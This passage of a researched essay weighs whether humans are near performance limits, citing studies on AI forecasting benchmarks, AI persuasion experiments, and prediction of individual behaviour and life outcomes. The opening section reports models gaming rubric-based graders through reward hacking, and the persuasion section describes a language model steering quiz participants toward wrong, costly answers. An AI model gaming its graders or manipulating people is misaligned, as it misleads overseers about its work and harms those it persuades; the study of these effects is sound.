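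But a model can learn to satisfy the criteria instead of doing the task. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on that criterion kept rising, while the stories' overall quality peaked after about 100 rounds and then fell. To counter this, they added a new criterion every 100 rounds. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same rise and fall, and proposes leaving out some criteria at random each round. It gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which counts as "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

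In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited the model with meeting. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original. The trained model covered more points, but its answers had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

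Checkable tasks have a version of this problem too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a program can pass weak tests without being correct. A programmer who notices this can write a better test. Similarly, researchers could see that the stories and medical answers were getting worse because they had a second judge that they trusted more than the grader. Philosophical disputes have no such judge, so a model could keep raising its score from the grader, and nobody could show that its philosophy had stopped improving.

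## Is human performance near the limit? The evidence from forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting is a part of human modelling in which researchers can measure how AI compares with people, because events such as elections show which forecasts were right. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

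By the summer of 2026, AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people and had beaten expert persuaders in text conversations. The forecasting results are still compatible with the prediction. The persuasion results count against the reasoning behind it, but they hardly test the prediction itself, because it is about getting people to act against their interests.

### How ForecastBench works

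A language model may have read about past elections in training, so a fair contest has to use questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only such questions, and the institute scores the forecasts after the events have happened. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes two types of question. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket, where people bet on events, and Metaculus, where they post forecasts. Each round has 250 questions of each type, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark.

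The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, point out. Comparing raw Brier scores would therefore favour whoever got the easier questions. For market questions, the benchmark's scoring rule corrects for this by subtracting the market's own Brier score, which treats the market price as a forecast:

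adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. If an AI system scored 0.070 on later questions on which the market scored 0.080, its raw score would be better than the superforecasters', but its adjusted score of −0.010 would be worse, because its questions were easier. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers must estimate their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

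### Parity on ForecastBench

In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 on the adjusted scale. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, from 0.117 to 0.102. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system, the best of them, was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was about 15%. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since it may only mean that there were too few questions to tell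 them apart. The Institute thought the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so under a public name. The Institute gives this more weight than success on dataset questions, where a forecaster can do well by looking up how often something happened in the past. Market questions more often concern unusual events that call for judgement. Cassi's harness breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast, and has another model check their reasoning before giving a probability.

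### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus has run a more direct comparison, in which professionals and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, as it calls the AI systems. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals 70%, it is

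100 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) ≈ −15

and zero would be a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each contest so far.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 is like giving 57% to an event the professionals gave 70%, and a score of −0.26 is like giving it 69.8%. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests, but in summer 2026 the p-value was 0.935, so that contest gave practically no evidence that they were better.

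The bots did worse in the middle of 2025 than they had a year earlier, and at the time Metaculus saw no clear trend. Extrapolating from those four contests would not have predicted how close the next one would be. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous contest.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. A bot won the summer cup, although forecasters on Metaculus had given that a 15% chance while the cup was under way. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The next cup runs until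 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### Luck and an old baseline

A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Suppose fifty independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% every time, and a rival says 60%. The rival will still get the better Brier score if fewer than 33 of the events happen, and there is a 22% chance of that. With hundreds of entrants, some near the top will have been lucky. Preseen's bot came third in the spring but finished outside the top five in the summer. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition matches. The people who enter also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The team contests are better evidence, because averaging over ten forecasters removes some of the luck and the humans are chosen professionals.

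In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline of people who forecast once, in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. The company cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals.

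This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was specifically about teams. The Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the baseline ages, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment doubts that another single round would fix the problem. It would prefer a continuing contest, with updates, on questions that decision-makers have asked.

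The best reply to the complaint about age comes from Metaculus, whose professionals make new forecasts in every contest. Good Judgment itself had cited these contests as a sign that people were still well ahead, which was true of the results published at the time. Wilson (2026) published the spring results about six weeks later in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they were 100% sure of a cut, which did happen, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. But a forecast of 92% for something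 that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so a single decision is weak evidence of who forecasts better. A forecast of 100% also gets the worst possible score if the event doesn't happen.

### Copying the market

ForecastBench's market questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a model could get a respectable score by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and that nobody had checked whether the same was true of the leading systems.

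Dominus calculated the value of copying. The benchmark's published index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted and rescaled Brier score. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of about 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price unchanged | 70.9 |
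| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The Institute's models did little better than someone who answers 50% to every question when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it. Neither lead remains significant after correcting for the number of entries tested, though Dominus thinks the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

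So copying can explain how a mediocre model gets a decent score, but not how Cassi's system did better than the price it was given. The superforecasters had the price too, and some of them wrote that they had used it. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market and lets a model revise the forecast if the two differ a lot. In an earlier version, this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Doing this is ordinary good practice for a human forecaster, but it means the benchmark measures how much a forecaster adds to what a crowd already knows, not how well it would do alone.

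The market questions may also be easier than they sound. On half of them, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event really has a 97% chance, a perfect forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.029, and someone who says 90% would average 0.034. Questions like this barely separate excellent forecasters from fairly good ones. Good Judgment adds that a sports database can settle some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas its clients bring new geopolitical problems. The overall scores mix geopolitics with share prices, sport and the weather, so they don't show how well AI would do on elections alone.

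### Conditional and long-range forecasts

Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that they had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in 2026, but were working on a benchmark to measure it.

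Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, a recession could be more likely if the Democrats win, but only because voters elect them when the economy is already failing. To isolate the effect of the election, a forecaster would have to hold fixed the state of the economy and anything else that affects both the election and later growth. Ten such factors with two possible values each would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to forecast. Nobody would ask a panel of people for that many forecasts, but an AI system could produce them. The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to check such answers. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an election.

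Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess. The summer cup covered four months, while many institutions plan years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over such periods. Nobody has tested this rigorously, because good AI forecasters are too new. It is also unclear how good the best human forecasters are at such questions. If AI's weakness at conditional forecasts turns out to be permanent, that would suggest a gap in its reasoning about people. So far, the evidence consists of one test of older systems and the impressions of experts.

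### Plateau or further gains

Both sides can explain why AI caught up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do about as well as trained people because they think neither people nor AI can do much better. Their opponents expect AI to pass the human level as it improves. Both sides therefore expect a period when the best people and the best AI systems perform similarly.

Scott Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, wrote on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that he had never found a decisive refutation of this prediction, and he proposed using it as a test. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then levels off, that level may be special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving far beyond that level, people should expect the same of other skills. He expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive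 answer within two.

If AI systems were level with superforecasters in July 2026 and keep improving at the earlier rate of roughly 0.015 a year, they should be 0.015 ahead by July 2027, about as far as they were behind in January 2026. If people are at the limit, the lead should stay close to zero. But the 95% interval for Cassi's lead over the market runs from 0.006 to 0.040, so noise could easily hide a difference of 0.015. A new superforecaster round would make such a difference much easier to detect if enough of its questions resolve.

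A plateau could also have other causes. AI progress might slow down generally, which would show up in unrelated tasks too. Or forecasts might keep improving without the comparison showing it. On market questions, ForecastBench compares forecasts with the market, and AI systems are beginning to trade in these markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and says that rivals with similar systems are now competing with his. If their trades make prices more accurate, an excellent forecaster's lead over the market will shrink even while its forecasts improve. Its raw Brier score on a comparable set of questions would still fall, because lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

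Further gains would be easier to interpret. Nobody can score better than the ceiling for long, so the gains would show that people had missed something in the available information. But Narayanan and Kapoor never quantify "meaningfully", so people could dispute whether a lead of 0.005 qualifies.

There is already some reason to expect further gains. Telling the Future said a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now says it overrated judgement. Human forecasters often use judgement in place of research that would take too long, while an AI system can do the research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Telling the Future estimates that the system can do in half an hour what would take its writer a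 week.

If he is right, speed matters in forecasting after all, because it determines how much of the available evidence a forecaster reads before the deadline. Many people study American elections full time, so Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that a trained team can extract nearly everything from the polls. They are less likely to be right about an election whose results few forecasters can read.

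AI that only matches human forecasters already makes a large practical difference. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. If hardness is measured by cost, forecasting is already much easier for AI than for people, whether or not its accuracy improves.

I also doubt

 that the result will say as much about other skills as Alexander suggests. A plateau would show that forecasting has little headroom, but the limit on predicting an election has no bearing on how light a bracket can be. Continued gains would tell us more, since they would refute one of the clearest claims that people are near a ceiling.

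### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these participants with others who had chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

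| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have said at any point. The coaching made no significant difference to their persuasiveness, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

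The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Earlier trials that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that giving people information is especially effective at changing their political views, and that conversations with more checkable claims persuade more. In the new experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of conversations. But the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so it can't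 show which of them mattered. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

Speed may account for the whole lead in these conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider speed decisive in only a few real tasks. They could reply that their prediction allows people simple automated tools, which the experiment didn't. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so debaters couldn't paste in facts they had prepared. Pasting from a well-organised file of facts might have helped them close some of the gap.

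In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and did not know their persuaders. A friend or doctor may have a kind of influence that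 debaters and chatbots lack.

### Persuading people against their own interests

These experiments show that expert persuaders are not near the ceiling for changing a stranger's mind by text, but they don't test whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, and people often give to charity because they want to. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay made this objection to an earlier test with a £20 bonus, and in these experiments the most anyone could lose was £1.

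Results about opinions may not carry over to actions that take money or effort. Another trial that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on what people do. Conversations packed with information worked best at changing opinions but were less effective at getting people to take political action. The researchers therefore told the AI in the charity experiment to focus on what each donation would achieve.

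A quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues provides a small but real case of an AI persuading people to act against their interests. Participants earned money for correct answers while a person or a language model tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The model was better than the human persuaders at steering participants to wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. But the human persuaders were online workers with a financial incentive, not trained persuaders, and the participants believed they were choosing the answer that would pay. It is easier to mislead someone about a fact than to get them to do something they know will harm them.

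*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events are already disproving the prediction about persuasion. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in debates. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. The participants in the debates had nothing at stake. The other cases are much more serious and suggest that a chatbot may contribute to terrible decisions, although it is hard to know what these people would have done without it. But people also talk others into terrible decisions, and the prediction was that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better at this than a trained person, which can only be tested by comparing the two.

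Researchers could make such a comparison without risking anyone's financial ruin. They might pay participants £50, then have an AI system or an experienced salesperson try to talk them into a bet that loses money on average, with the odds clearly shown. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

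## How well can AI predict what individual people will decide?

The persuasion experiments measured how much people's opinions changed on average, so they don't show whether an AI system could have predicted which participants would change their minds. Predicting the average result of an experiment is much easier than predicting one participant's answer, and predicting how someone's life will turn out years later seems harder still.

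An invented experiment shows how far apart the first two are. Suppose 1,000 people read a message in favour of a new tax, 1,000 others read something unrelated, and everyone then rates the tax from 0 to 100. The message raises the average rating by 3 points, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20. With groups this large, the measured difference has a standard error of only 0.9 points, so it is a fairly stable thing to predict. But someone who knows the effect exactly still knows almost nothing about any one reader. The two averages lie 1.5 points either side of the overall average, so the message accounts for only

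1.5² / (1.5² + 20²) ≈ 0.6%

of the variance in ratings.

### Average results of experiments

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 answer in the role of many invented respondents, some shown one version of the material and some another. The difference between the two groups' answers was the model's prediction of the effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, at least matching the accuracy of human forecasters.

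Two years later, *Nature* published a version of the study, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026). It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and again finds a strong correlation. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so it can't come only from results in the training data.

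Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size badly wrong. If three messages have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Steve Bickley (2026), an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study, notes that GPT-4 made roughly this mistake, estimating effects at about twice their real size. *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz (2026), adds that human forecasters exaggerate too. A campaign could still use such predictions to choose between messages, but not to decide whether the best one is worth its cost. Once someone has measured the error, they can easily reduce it by halving every prediction.

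Bickley also mentions that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Neither can therefore have reached the limit of possible accuracy, because each contained information that the other lacked.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried 15 megastudies, which are large studies that each test many interventions at once. The correlations were lower there, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Part of the drop might come from the measure itself. Suppose a model's predictions miss the true effects by a typical 2.5 points, at random. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is

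4 / √(4² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.85

but if they have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is only 0.37. Interventions that all aim at the same outcome may well differ little in their effects, and a model can then look much worse without making larger errors.

Performance was similarly good but uneven in other tests. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had models forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Simulating Public Opinion* cites work in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome of published field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and on those outside Western countries.

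Accuracy also falls when researchers test who responds to a treatment as well as whether people respond. Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, a review of this work, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect might be that a discount raises sales, and an interaction that it raises sales to poorer customers but not to richer ones. Predicting interactions is only a small step from predicting the average towards predicting individuals, yet GPT-4 did much worse at it.

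### Right averages from the wrong people

A simulation can match a group's average answer and still be wrong about every person in the group. If half the group answers 1 on a nine-point scale and half answers 9, the average is 5. A model that predicts 5 for everyone matches the average but is four points off for each person.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), named for this kind of failure, used eleven language models in place of the participants in nine laboratory experiments on operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order. Larger models usually reproduced more of the findings. In the Qwen family, for example, the smallest model failed on six of the nine experiments, while the largest succeeded on seven. Two experiments remained difficult even for the strongest models.

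*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic simulated data don't show that a model can predict what an intervention will do. For instance, a model could reproduce today's spread of opinion on a tax but be quite wrong about how a campaign would change it. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simulating people and predicting them as separate uses of AI that need separate validation.

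Training models on individual answers helps them match the spread of people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies new to it, their best model came 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers than the same model without this training. It also did 13% better than GPT-4o, with only 14 billion weights. The gain suggests that the original model's errors came partly from a lack of suitable training. But as with the simulated Czech voters, a good match for the group doesn't show that the model can predict any one person.

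### What a crowd will fund

A crowd's decision is also an aggregate, and researchers have compared how well AI and experienced people predict it. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody yet knew their final totals. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons), and the results gave a ranking.

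The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the ranking by money actually raised. The model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The human evaluators were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. Their correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best evaluator ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly.

The three researchers suggest that models do better partly because they are consistent, while a person may judge the same two projects differently on different days. But averaging many people's judgements should cancel most of that inconsistency, and the averaged judgements didn't beat the best model either. So the managers must also have been worse at spotting signs of success in the project descriptions, or at least at weighing those signs.

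With only 30 projects, the correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9, by a standard approximation. Picking the best of many models after the fact also inflates the correlation. The managers had experience evaluating business options but no record as forecasters. Still, the result shows that a group of experienced people can be much less accurate than is possible when they predict what a crowd will do. It is not evidence of whether Gemini could have predicted which projects any one backer would choose.

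### One person's next choice

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, a model that predicts single choices, and described it in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, on written records of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each record included the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose, but training penalised only errors in predicting the choices. When tested on people whose records were left out of training, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the specialised models psychologists had built for such tasks. Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure.

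*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes a claim that Centaur could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". The paper notes that this claim soon drew pointed criticism, as researchers disagreed about what such a model predicts.

A choice can be predicted without understanding how the person makes it. Suppose a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and has picked the left one ten times in a row. She will probably pick it again. A program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice would be right most of the time, even though it ignores how she weighs her winnings. To test whether a model captures how people weigh their winnings, a researcher can change the situation so that the old pattern no longer applies, for example by telling participants to lose as much money as possible. People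 would switch to the worse machine, but a model that had only learned to continue the pattern would keep predicting the better one.

This matters less to a shop predicting what a regular customer will buy next week than to someone predicting how that customer would respond to a situation she has never faced. Centaur's test also included a long run of the same person's earlier choices in the same task, which forecasters outside the laboratory often lack.

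### Simulated individuals

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. People don't always repeat their own answers, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the participants' consistency:

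normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share of answers the person repeats

Park and colleagues reported an average normalised accuracy of 0.85, which many people have quoted as 85% accuracy. Normalised accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the model matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If the model matches 68% of someone's answers and she repeats 80% of them, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, but the model still gets 32% of her answers wrong.

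Dividing by consistency makes sense, since nobody could predict answers that a person gives at random. But consistency isn't quite the ceiling. Suppose that each time someone meets a yes-or-no question, she gives her usual answer with chance *p*. Her two answers agree with chance

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is 80% if *p* is about 0.89. A model that always predicts her usual answer would be right 89% of the time, more often than she agrees with herself, and its normalised accuracy would be 1.11. So a model at 68% may have about 21 points of headroom instead of the 12 that the division suggests.

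The measure can also flatter a model that knows nothing about individuals. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to some question. A program that says yes for a randomly chosen 80% of them, and no for the rest, matches

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the answers. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.85, even though it can't tell any person from any other. Saying yes for everyone would score 1.00. Park and colleagues' simulations weren't as empty as this, because those built from interviews did better than those built only from facts such as age and sex. But the headline figure alone doesn't show how much the model had learned about each person.

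A stricter test is whether the people who gave higher answers than others also had simulations that gave higher answers. The random program fails this test because its expected correlation is zero. Developers now sell or study such simulations of individuals as "digital twins". Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study which found that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they model. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly concludes that simulated subjects sometimes come close to real human behaviour but are unreliable replacements for human subjects.

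### How a child's life turns out

The best evidence on predicting life outcomes comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used data from a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, tested the children, and visited their homes. Narayanan, who expects little room for improvement in election forecasting, was one of the paper's many authors.

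The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or faced material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Contestants had to predict these outcomes for the other half. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them made with machine learning.

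The organisers scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every family the average. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, according to the slides of Salganik and Edin (2024), *The unpredictability of life outcomes*. For the other four outcomes it was about 0.05. An R² of 0.19 means that 81% of the squared error remained. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the best team's typical error on a child's grades was only 10% smaller than that of someone who had never heard of the child and guessed the average. At 0.05 the reduction is under 3%.

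A simple statistical model did nearly as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. It used only the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something similar.

The teams used different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Combining submissions therefore helped very little, unlike combining GPT-4 with human forecasters. Every team found some of the same children easy to predict and struggled with the same few, especially children with unusually high or low grades.

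The teams may have agreed because they had extracted nearly all the predictive information in the data, as when quite different methods predicted the German voters' choices equally well. But they may also have all faced the same obstacle to learning. The contest ran in 2017, before modern language models, so some of the gap between these results and those for survey experiments may come from the methods. The two scores aren't directly comparable anyway, because one measures differences between experiments and the other measures differences between people.

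### Where the errors came from

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families and interviewed 73 people. They chose many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, had been much better or worse than the winning algorithm predicted. The person who led each interview didn't know how the child's grades compared with the prediction.

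| Child | Predicted average grade | Actual average grade | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after she was nine, and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | For one term he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt helped her and her mother |
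| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out |

Bella's and Charles's troubles began after the survey data ended, so even a better questionnaire at age nine couldn't have recorded them. Lola's neighbour was already getting her ready for school each morning when Lola was young, but nobody had asked about that. When asked how close she felt to her mother, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, so nobody could distinguish her in the data from children with a merely distant mother.

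These explanations rely on hindsight. Other children lose a parent and keep up their grades, so knowing of a death would have changed the prediction for Bella without making it certain. Different things had mattered in each family, and the interviews did not turn up a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

Lundberg and colleagues call all these gaps sources of irreducible error, meaning differences in outcome between children who look identical in the data. Like the Brier score, squared error divides into two parts:

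expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error is the gap between an algorithm's prediction and the true average outcome for children with the same data. It can be large when there are many variables and few cases. Suppose an expert cut the 12,942 variables down to 1,000, and allowed only for each variable's own effect and for interactions between pairs. The model would still have

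1,000 + (1,000 × 999) / 2 = 500,500

numbers to estimate, from the 2,121 children whose grades the teams could see.

More knowledge from outside the data could replace some of those cases. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that experts on childhood had enough of this knowledge. A language model is trained on far more writing about childhoods than any expert has read, and might be able to identify which of the 500,500 numbers to ignore, so more capable AI could reduce learning error. It would need more information about the child to reduce the irreducible error.

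### A low ceiling or missing data

When predictions are poor, people often say that AI needs more data. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this can mean more cases, more variables or both, with different effects. More children with the same variables would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables about the same children would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the AI would have more to learn from the same number of cases. Adding both could raise or lower total error, depending on whether there were enough extra children for the AI to learn how to use the extra variables.

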